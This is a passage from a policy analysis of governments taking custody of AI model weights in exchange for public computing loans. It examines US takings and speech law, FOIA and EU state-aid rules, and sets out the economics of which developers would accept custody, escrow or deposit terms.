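Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it gave the government. It sued because the law let the EPA use this data when considering rivals' applications and publish much of it. The U.S. Supreme Court decided the case mainly by asking what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. The rules had changed twice, so there were three answers:

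| When Monsanto submitted the data | What pesticide law then provided | Was there a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No rule on how the government could use or disclose the data | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | A guarantee of confidentiality for trade secrets that the company had marked | Possibly, if the EPA broke the guarantee without adequate payment |
| After September 30, 1978 | Limited periods of protection, with much of the data open to the public | No |

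In the last period, Monsanto knew the conditions and still submitted its data so it could sell pesticides. The Court held that this was a voluntary exchange, as long as the conditions were rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

A custody clause in a computing loan fits this reasoning well. The start-up would have read the terms before accepting $5.4 million of computing, so it would have little reason to expect anything other than handing over the weights as agreed.

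The government could still owe money for what it does during the middle period. If it promised in the contract to keep the weights secret for five years and an official gave them to another company after two, the start-up could have a strong claim for compensation as well as for breach of contract.

In its ruling on the earliest period, the Court held that Monsanto could not rely on the Trade Secrets Act as a promise of confidentiality, even though that general criminal law already punished officials who disclosed trade secrets without authority. O'Connor disagreed, arguing that a criminal penalty should create at least as strong an expectation of secrecy as the later guarantee did. Until a court adopts her view, the start-up needs an express promise of confidentiality in its contract.

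Even a company with a good claim to compensation may not be able to stop the government from taking its property. The Court held that Monsanto could not get an order blocking a lawful taking for public use when it could sue for compensation afterwards. It also held that the use could be public even if rival companies benefited most.

Compensation also wouldn't cover every loss. In a footnote, the Court explained that a company can't claim compensation for sales it loses because disclosure shows customers that its pesticide is harmful. If government tests on a deposited model revealed a dangerous ability and customers left, the start-up would probably have no Fifth Amendment claim for the lost sales.

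### Horne and the raisins

In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court limited what a government can treat as a voluntary exchange. To keep the raisin market stable, a federal programme required growers to set aside part of their crop for the government without payment, 47% in one season and 30% in the next. The Horne family refused and turned away the trucks the government sent to collect the raisins. The government fined them the raisins' market value, about $480,000, plus a penalty of just over $200,000.

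The Court ruled for the Hornes, holding that the government must compensate owners when it takes physical possession of their goods, whatever its purpose and however much property they have left. The government argued that the family had chosen to sell raisins and could have sold the grapes for wine. The Court replied that selling one's own produce is not a special benefit that the government can grant in return for part of the crop. It distinguished Monsanto's licence, which was to sell dangerous chemicals rather than a healthy food.

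Computing time on a state supercomputer is much more like Monsanto's licence, because the start-up has no existing right to it. The Court's discussion of an older case also helps the government. Maryland could require oyster packers to hand over 10% of their shells because the state owned the oysters before anyone harvested them. A government could make the same argument about its accelerators. The comparison is weaker for the weights, which also depend on the start-up's code, data and engineers. The government's position would be strongest if the loan contract gave it defined rights in the weights as soon as they existed.

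Horne would matter more if a government required a deposit from every company that wanted to sell an AI model, including those that paid for their own computers. Developers would compare their models to the raisins in Horne. The government would compare them to pesticides, and its argument would be stronger for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon than for one that drafts letters.

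### Valancourt and the deposit of books

The D.C. Circuit's *Valancourt Books, LLC v. Garland* (2023) is the closest case on deposits. Valancourt is a small publisher that its founder and his husband run from their home in Virginia. In 2018 the US Copyright Office demanded one copy of each of 341 books for the Library of Congress, and later reduced the list to 240. Valancourt said it could not afford to comply and offered to sell the books at cost. If it refused, it faced a fine of up to $250 per book, plus the books' retail price and possibly another $2,500.

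The appeals court held that this was a taking. Authors get copyright automatically when they write something down, and they keep it even if they ignore the demand for copies, so Valancourt would have given up its books for nothing. The court noted that deposits had once been part of a real exchange. Authors had to deposit a copy to get copyright under the 1790 law, and they could lose their copyright by refusing a demand under the 1909 law. Later changes meant that copyright no longer depended on the deposit, but authors still had to make it. The Department of Justice (2024) told Congress that it would not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision.

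For the start-up, the outcome would depend mostly on when the government asks for the weights. If the start-up accepts a deposit clause before training, it agrees to hand over the weights in exchange for computing. If the government first asks on day 91 and threatens a fine, the start-up has already received the computing under the old terms and gets nothing new for obeying. The government could avoid this problem by offering something in return, such as a second allocation or free hosting.

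Valancourt doesn't settle the matter for weights, because the court ruled only on printed books. The Copyright Office had also offered to accept electronic copies, but the court didn't decide whether demanding those would be a taking. Unlike a publisher that hands over a printed book, the start-up would still have its weights after uploading a copy, though they would no longer be secret.

Courts disagree about how to judge that loss. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, which Musser describes, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies disclose their ingredients. One judge in the majority thought that publishing a trade secret destroys all its value, so the state must always pay. Another preferred a test that weighs the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. Under either approach, keeping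 an encrypted copy in an agent's vault would be much easier to defend than publishing the weights.

### How much the government might owe

Under Horne, compensation is usually the property's market value when the government takes it. If the government published the start-up's weights on day 91 without the right to, the start-up could claim a large part of the expected $16 million profit. If the government stored an encrypted copy and never opened it, the start-up might win its case but receive very little.

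The government would want to subtract the $5.4 million of computing it had already provided from any compensation. In Horne, three justices argued that a court should deduct any increase in raisin prices that the programme had caused, but the majority refused to offset such general benefits. A loan to one company is a more specific benefit, so a court might treat it differently. The contract could avoid this dispute by stating what the government receives in return for the computing.

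The law could also name an arbitrator to value the weights. Musser recommends this for AI regulation in general because courts are less likely to strike down an entire law if it gives companies a way to seek compensation. The Massachusetts tobacco law provided no such way, whereas the Supreme Court accepted a pesticide law that sent companies to arbitration first.

### Limits on conditions

Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, a government may not use benefits to pressure people into giving up constitutional rights. Scholars disagree about how this applies to secrets. Some think a company has no claim if the law never promised confidentiality, while others think the government can't make a company give up its property rights in information to get a licence.

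A condition is safer when it is closely related to the benefit. The government has an obvious reason to ask for a copy of the model it helped train. It would have much more trouble justifying a demand for every model the start-up has built, or for the weights of its next model if that one was trained on a commercial cloud.

The start-up also needs a real choice. In a country where the state owned most of the accelerators, a developer could argue that it had to accept the terms or leave the business. In a case about cable equipment on apartment buildings, the Supreme Court held that New York could not defend its rule by saying that landlords could avoid it if they stopped renting. But those landlords already owned their buildings, while the start-up would be asking for something it did not yet have.

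### Whether weights are speech

If weights count as speech, the First Amendment would add another limit. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers their status unclear but still recommends that any licensing system include speech protections.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. The argument rests partly on litigation in the 1990s by Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program without an export licence. A district court treated his source code as speech because researchers use code to explain ideas. The appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, the version that gives instructions to a machine. Its decision is not binding today. Weights seem closer to object code, since nobody can follow an argument by reading 400 billion numbers.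 A developer could answer that researchers publish weights so that others can study them.

If the government holds only a deposit copy, the start-up can still publish its weights, so its speech is not restricted. Exclusive custody prevents publication, and a court that treated weights as speech might see this as a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it occurs. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. A loan condition is more likely to survive a court challenge than a general ban, because the start-up can decline the loan.

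Even so, the government can't use its money to control speech outside the programme it pays for. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV abroad had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. A contract that barred the start-up from publishing this one model would be easier to defend than one that barred it from publishing any model. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept an approval system for releasing models, even if the First Amendment applies, as long as the system has procedural safeguards. In a custody contract, those could include written reasons, a short deadline and a quick appeal to a judge.

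A developer might also object that a deposit forces it to speak. xAI made that argument against AB 2013. According to MLex (2026), the judge saw "a distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI would win on this point. The argument is weaker for a sealed deposit, because the developer would tell the public nothing.

### Public-records requests

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, so a competitor could ask for a deposited model. The act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from a person or company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A model deposited under a confidentiality clause should therefore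 be exempt.

Under exclusive custody, a competitor might argue that the agency did not obtain the weights from the start-up, because the agency's own supercomputer produced them. The contract should state that the start-up created the weights and supplies them in confidence. It should also require the agency to tell the start-up about any request and give it time to go to court. The exemption would be harder to use once a contractual confidentiality period ended, as it eventually does under the Genesis terms.

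Escrow offers more protection. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that research data owned by a private group with a federal grant were not agency records, because the agency had never obtained them, though it had the right to. The same reasoning should cover weights that a private agent holds before any release. States have their own public-records laws, which a state university or computing centre would need to check separately.

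### European law on trade secrets and state aid

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 protects information that is secret, that is valuable because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Weights should usually meet this definition. The directive does not override laws that require a company to give information to public authorities in the public interest, so it would not by itself block a deposit. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires fair compensation when a government deprives someone of their possessions.

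The directive also lets someone who lawfully has a product study and test it to learn its secrets, unless they have a legal duty not to. A government with a deposit copy could therefore argue that it was free to work out the start-up's methods. The start-up should make sure the contract forbids such study.

European law limits what developers can keep secret even if they never deposit their weights. *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*, a guide from the law firm Steptoe, notes that data-protection rulings give people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, even when the company claims a trade secret. A company can meet that duty with an explanation, without handing over its weights.

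State aid rules are a bigger difference from American law. Article 107 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union generally prohibits governments from giving selected companies an advantage that distorts competition and affects trade between member states. Computing provided below the market price can be such an advantage. Aid of up to €300,000 per company over three years is exempt, but the start-up's 90-day loan is worth far more. The European Commission can order a government to recover illegal aid with interest, which could bankrupt the start-up.

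The deposit might help the government argue that it gave no aid. If the government receives a licence that a private investor would have paid $5.4 million for, it can argue that it bought the licence at a fair price. It would need an independent valuation, and a sealed escrow copy that the government may never use would be hard to value that highly.

Otherwise, the government could use the research exemption in the General Block Exemption Regulation of 2014, which lets a state cover up to 45% of a small company's costs for developing a new product from research. The $5.4 million loan would fit if the whole project cost at least $12 million. The limit rises by 15 percentage points if the company shares its results widely, for example as open-source software, which favours developers that publish their weights. The Commission has been revising the regulation, so a government would have to check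 the current percentages. Serving customers is not research, so the exemption would not cover $8.8 million of free hosting. A European government that hosted the start-up's model would probably have to charge the market price.

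## Would developers accept these terms?

The companies that build the most capable models would almost certainly refuse to let a government hold the only copy of their weights, because they can rent far more computing power than a government could lend them. Universities and small companies have fewer alternatives. With the figures used below, a hypothetical start-up would gain about $1 million by accepting exclusive government custody, and over $5 million if the government asked only for a copy in escrow.

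### How much computing governments have

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 large AI machines. Companies' share of the machines' total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public share fell below 20%. According to Epoch AI, the total performance of public machines grew 1.8-fold a year, against 2.7-fold for private ones. If both rates held for another year, the public share would now be about 14%. These figures are rough, because the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity. The true public share may be lower if companies disclose less about their machines than governments do.

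Newer figures show the same pattern. The Chinese news report *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the AI chips now in use equal more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. Five American companies controlled about 71% of the total at the end of 2025. Only 27 new machines joined the November 2026 TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, the fewest since the list began in 1993. The organisers say new hardware is increasingly going into AI data centres instead. The list is also a poor guide to AI capacity, since the Chinese machine at the top has no accelerators.

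The largest public AI machine planned in the United States is Solstice, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*, Solstice will have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, and a smaller machine called Equinox will have 10,000. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* page describes both as in the early stages of development. South Korea's government has bought a little over 10,000 accelerators for public projects, according to the OECD's *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing the leading companies use. The table converts all these figures to H100 equivalents.

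| Computing | Approximate size in H100s |
|---|---|
| Venado, at Los Alamos | 2,600 |
| Korea's first public purchase | 21,000 |
| Equinox (planned) | 23,000 |
| Solstice (planned) | 230,000 |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | 1.2 million |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.7 million |

Lending OpenAI all of the Department of Energy's Solstice system would add only about an eighth to the computing power the company was using a year ago. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, a rate at which it would spend the value of the start-up's whole loan, $5.4 million, in about an hour.

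### Who needs a public loan

A start-up with $5.4 million from investors can turn down the government's offer and train the same model on 1,000 accelerators rented from a commercial cloud for 90 days. If its own country has no large data centre, it can rent them abroad, unless its data have to stay in the country.

Universities rarely have that kind of money, and most have no profits to lose, so they are the most likely to accept custody, as the researchers behind Foresight did to get NHS records. But academics usually want to publish their models so that others can check the results, and a ban on doing so could deter some of them.

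National champions, the home-grown developers that a government chooses to support, often rely on the state for contracts, finance and computing, which makes it hard for them to refuse its terms. But the government also needs them to succeed, so it has a reason not to impose terms that would drive away their customers. South Korea's state-backed developers, for example, have published their weights. Where the state partly owns a developer, it can give instructions as a shareholder, and custody would add little to its control.

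### The start-up's choice

Suppose the government asks for exclusive custody for two years and charges the start-up normal prices for hosting. The start-up saves $5.4 million on training. It expects the commercial harms of public hosting, such as downtime and lost customers, to cost it 25% of its $16 million profit. It also sees a 2% chance that the weights will leak from the government's site, which would destroy the $20 million that an acquirer might pay for the company. Its gain from accepting is:

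$5.4m − (25% × $16m) − (2% × $20m) = $5.4m − $4m − $0.4m = $1m

The start-up should accept, but only by a small margin, since it would refuse if it expected to lose more than about 31% of its profit. The earlier estimates of losses from maintenance days and customers worried about privacy total about $1.1 million a year, or 13% of profit, so the 25% figure allows for lost foreign sales and slower updates.

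The calculation assumes that the start-up could pay for the training itself. If it couldn't, it would have no model to sell without the loan, and accepting would be worth $11.6 million ($16 million less the $4.4 million of expected losses). A government can therefore demand much more from a start-up that has failed to find investors.

The start-up might also value the government's security. In the earlier example, thieves had a 5% chance each year of stealing the weights from the company, an expected loss of about $2 million over two years. If the start-up believed that figure, moving its only copy somewhere safer would raise its gain from $1 million to about $3 million.

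### Why a more successful company would refuse

Suppose another company expects a profit of $1 billion from a model trained with the same loan. If public hosting reduced that profit by 25%, the company would lose $250 million to save $5.4 million on computing. It would refuse even if public hosting reduced its profit by only 1%, or $10 million.

In general, a developer that cares only about money should accept if

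C > dP + qL

where C is the value of the computing, d is the share of profit it expects to lose, P is its profit without custody, q is the chance of a leak and L is what a leak would cost. For the start-up, L is 1.25 times P. If the same ratio holds for other developers, a loan worth $5.4 million on these terms will attract only those that expect a profit below about $20 million.

A larger loan of computing time could in principle persuade the billion-dollar company. Its expected loss, including the risk of a leak, is $275 million, enough to rent about 51,000 accelerators for 90 days. To cover that loss, the government would have to lend one company half of Solstice for three months, and the company would be no better off than if it had rented commercial machines.

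Some developers would refuse for reasons other than money, as Anthropic did when it rejected the Pentagon's terms at the risk of losing billions in revenue.

### Who applies when the terms are strict

Strict terms deter the developers with the most to lose, so they change who applies. The table shows what custody would cost, including a 2% risk of a leak, for five hypothetical developers that could each use a $5.4 million loan.

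| Expected profit | Cost if hosting loses 25% of profit | Cost if hosting loses 40% of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $1.1 million | $1.7 million |
| $10 million | $2.8 million | $4.3 million |
| $16 million (the start-up) | $4.4 million | $6.8 million |
| $40 million | $11.0 million | $17.0 million |
| $100 million | $27.5 million | $42.5 million |

The five developers expect an average profit of $34 million. If hosting costs them 25% of profit, only the three with the lowest expected profits accept, and their average is $10 million. At 40% the start-up drops out too, and the average falls to $7 million, a pattern economists call adverse selection.

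Dishonest developers are also more likely to apply than honest ones. A start-up that plans to smuggle out a copy of its weights, or to retrain the model elsewhere after a few months, expects to lose less by accepting custody. The host therefore can't treat a developer's willingness to sign as evidence of good faith.

How much it matters if developers refuse these terms depends on why the government wants the weights. A programme for universities loses little if rich companies stay away. A government that wants control over the most dangerous models has a bigger problem, because those models will often come from companies that never apply. There could be exceptions, such as a biology model that earns almost nothing but could help someone make a weapon.

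### OpenAI at Los Alamos

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to let the government hold a copy of its weights on Venado but kept some say in how the laboratories use the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) promises a "careful and selective review of use cases" for nuclear security work, with advice from OpenAI researchers who hold security clearances. The company had political reasons to agree. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* reports that OpenAI presented the deal as part of its effort to work with the new Trump administration.

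OpenAI gave up very little in the deal. It kept its own copies and all its other customers, and researchers at three nuclear weapons laboratories were never going to account for a large share of its sales. It also didn't need Venado to train the model, so it could have refused the deal without losing anything it depended on. The start-up, by contrast, would be agreeing to custody before its model existed, in return for the computing power needed to build it.

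### Models on other companies' machines

Developers already keep their weights on other companies' computers. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents from Google and SpaceX, which both develop competing models.

Developers therefore don't object to outside hosting as such. But a cloud customer can spread its models over several hosts and remove its weights if one raises its prices, while a start-up under exclusive government custody has one host and can't leave. That host can also pass laws and start investigations, and it might be one of the start-up's customers.

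### Microsoft's rights in OpenAI's models

Microsoft's deal with OpenAI is closer to a custody condition, because Microsoft supplied computing and also obtained rights in the models. The two companies last changed the terms on April 27, 2026. According to Microsoft (2026):

- Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud. They still appear first on Microsoft's, unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to.
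- OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total.
- Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

Microsoft is also a major shareholder, with a 27% stake according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.

OpenAI, a leading developer, traded rights in its models for computing in this deal, and a government could cite that as a precedent. But OpenAI got much more than a training run in return, including a large investor and a company to sell its products, and it kept its own copies of the models.

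Microsoft's rights have weakened as OpenAI has found other partners. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, reports that Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's cloud business in late 2025. Amazon then said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft's exclusive licence ended soon afterwards. This looks like Vernon's obsolescing bargain, with Microsoft as the investor whose early terms did not last. A government that lends a start-up its first computers should expect similar pressure to renegotiate if the start-up does well.

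| Arrangement | What the developer gets | What the other side gets | Can the developer run its model elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI at Los Alamos | A partnership with the government | A copy for approved researchers | Yes |
| Rented cloud | Computing | A fee | Yes |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Computing, investment and sales | A licence, shares and a capped share of revenue | Yes |
| Exclusive custody | Computing | The only copy | No |

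### Korea's national computing centre

South Korea offered companies money but wanted control when it looked for partners in 2025 to build a National AI Computing Center costing up to 2.5 trillion won. More than 100 companies came to a briefing, according to Financial News (2026), but none had bid when the first tender closed on May 30. The government repeated the tender on the same terms from June 2 to June 13, and again nobody bid.

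Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Sees Zero Bids Twice in a Row* reports that the terms put companies off. The government wanted 51% of the company that would run the centre, but capped its own investment at 200 billion won and left private partners to raise the rest. If the company closed down, the private partners would have to buy out the government's shares with interest. One industry insider complained that companies had to accept liability for a project with little prospect of profit.

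In September the government tried again with easier terms. It cut the public stake to below 30% and dropped the buy-out clause, according to Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Reopened for Bids with Government Stake Below 30%*. It also dropped a rule that half of the centre's AI chips had to be Korean by 2030, and raised the tax credit for investors from 1–10% to 15–25%. In October, a group led by Samsung SDS, Samsung's technology services company, made the only bid. The government finalised the deal in May 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Consortium Finalized as Operator for National AI Computing Center Project*. Public bodies are putting in 116 billion won of the first 400 billion, for a 29% stake.

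The government made so many changes at once that it is hard to say which one made the difference. Politics may also have mattered. Asia Business Daily's *First Public Call for AI Computing Center Draws Zero Applications* suggests that some companies were waiting for a new government, and the second tender came too soon after the government changed to rule that out.

The dispute was about who would own and run a data centre, so it can't show how developers would react to a demand for their weights. But Kim (2026), in *The State Is Paying for AI. What Does the Public Own?*, points out that the first terms made companies responsible for running the centre without giving them the authority an operator normally has. Custody would create the same problem, because a start-up under public hosting would have to answer to its customers for machines it didn't control.

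The easier terms also had drawbacks for Korea. With only one bidder, the government had no rival offer to compare, and Kim points out that the government now has to protect the public interest through contracts it hasn't fully published.

### Diebold in North Carolina

Diebold, an American maker of voting machines, gave up the North Carolina market rather than accept an escrow rule. In 2005 the state began to require manufacturers to deposit all code relevant to how their machines worked. State officials and political party chairs could then examine it for security flaws. According to a summary by DWW, a company that broke the law could face a criminal conviction and a fine of up to $100,000.

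Diebold said it couldn't comply, because its machines used other companies' software, such as Microsoft Windows, and it didn't have the source code. In November it asked a court to protect it from prosecution, and the judge refused. The state approved Diebold's machines anyway on December 1, as Carlson (2005) reported in *North Carolina Certifies Voting Machine Vendors*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had already intervened in Diebold's case, continued to press the matter in court. On December 22 Diebold withdrew. Robertson (2005) reported in *Diebold withdraws as N.C. voting equipment vendor; only one left* that this left only one approved supplier. Counties had to replace their equipment by the spring.

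The remaining supplier, Election Systems & Software, had publicly said it could meet the escrow requirement, according to EFF's *Board of Elections Ignores Rules to Escrow Code, Identify Programmers*. It told reporters that it regularly did so in other parts of the country. The rule was therefore workable for at least one company, though the state lost most of its choice of suppliers.

Like Diebold, a start-up might not have the right to deposit everything in a weight escrow if it used a safety filter or software library from another company. The contract could require it to deposit everything it has the right to deposit, list the rest, and say where the government could buy a licence. North Carolina's law was also harsher than an ordinary escrow, because outsiders could read the code without waiting for a release event. A developer might accept a sealed deposit but refuse to let politicians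 inspect it.

### Packages that developers might accept

A government that found exclusive custody too unpopular could shorten it, take only a copy, or let developers pay to avoid it. The table shows a developer's gain or loss under several packages, compared with renting commercial machines at full price. It assumes a deposit copy held by the government would cost a developer 2% of its profit because some buyers would distrust the arrangement. It also assumes a 2% risk of a leak over two years for a government copy, and a 0.5% risk for an encrypted copy held by an independent agent.

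| Package | Start-up expecting $16 million | Company expecting $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive custody for two years | +$1.0 million | −$270 million |
| Exclusive custody for one year | +$3.2 million | −$132 million |
| Deposit copy held by the government | +$4.7 million | −$40 million |
| Escrow with an independent agent | +$5.3 million | −$0.9 million |
| Choice of two-year custody or full price | +$1.0 million | $0 |

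Returning the weights after a year would halve the start-up's losses. The government would lose little, because in the earlier calculation its threat to switch off the model stopped working after about 11 months. A government that wanted to keep hospitals running could retain a deposit copy after the year ended.

**An independent agent and narrow release conditions.** Escrow comes close to being acceptable even to the billion-dollar company, but much depends on the release conditions. The founders would lose little by agreeing to release on insolvency, because their company would be worth little to them by then, though their creditors might object. An official's finding of danger could trigger a release while the business was thriving. If the start-up saw a 2% chance of that, and a release would cost it $20 million, this condition would have an expected cost of $400,000.

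**Payment for hosting.** If the government hosted the start-up's model for free, the start-up's gain from two years of exclusive custody would rise from $1.0 million to $9.8 million, but the government would spend another $8.8 million. Paying the start-up only for the profit it loses on maintenance days would cost about $530,000 over the two years.

Governments can also compensate companies with computing capacity. When Korea bought accelerators in 2025, the three companies that agreed to run them kept about 20% for their own use, according to Kim. In the 2026 round, the operators' share was 34%. The ministry hasn't published the operators' costs, so outsiders can't tell whether either share was fair compensation.

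Developers could either pay the market rate for public computing and keep exclusive control of their weights, or use it for free and place the weights in government custody. Nobody would lose a commercial option they already had, and the custody condition might be easier to defend in court because developers would have a real alternative. The government would also learn from each choice, since a developer that paid in full would probably expect a profit above $20 million. But the most valuable models would stay out of custody.

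The government could bring some of those developers back with a third option, half-price computing for anyone who put a copy of the weights in escrow. The start-up would gain $2.6 million, so it would prefer this to free computing with exclusive custody. A developer expecting $100 million would gain about $2.1 million and accept too, although it would have refused custody. The developer expecting $4 million would still choose custody, and the billion-dollar company would still pay full price. The government would spend $2.7 million on each escrow customer instead of $5.4 million. A start-up or university that couldn't raise the other $2.7 million would still have to accept custody, unless the government lent it the money or waived the fee.
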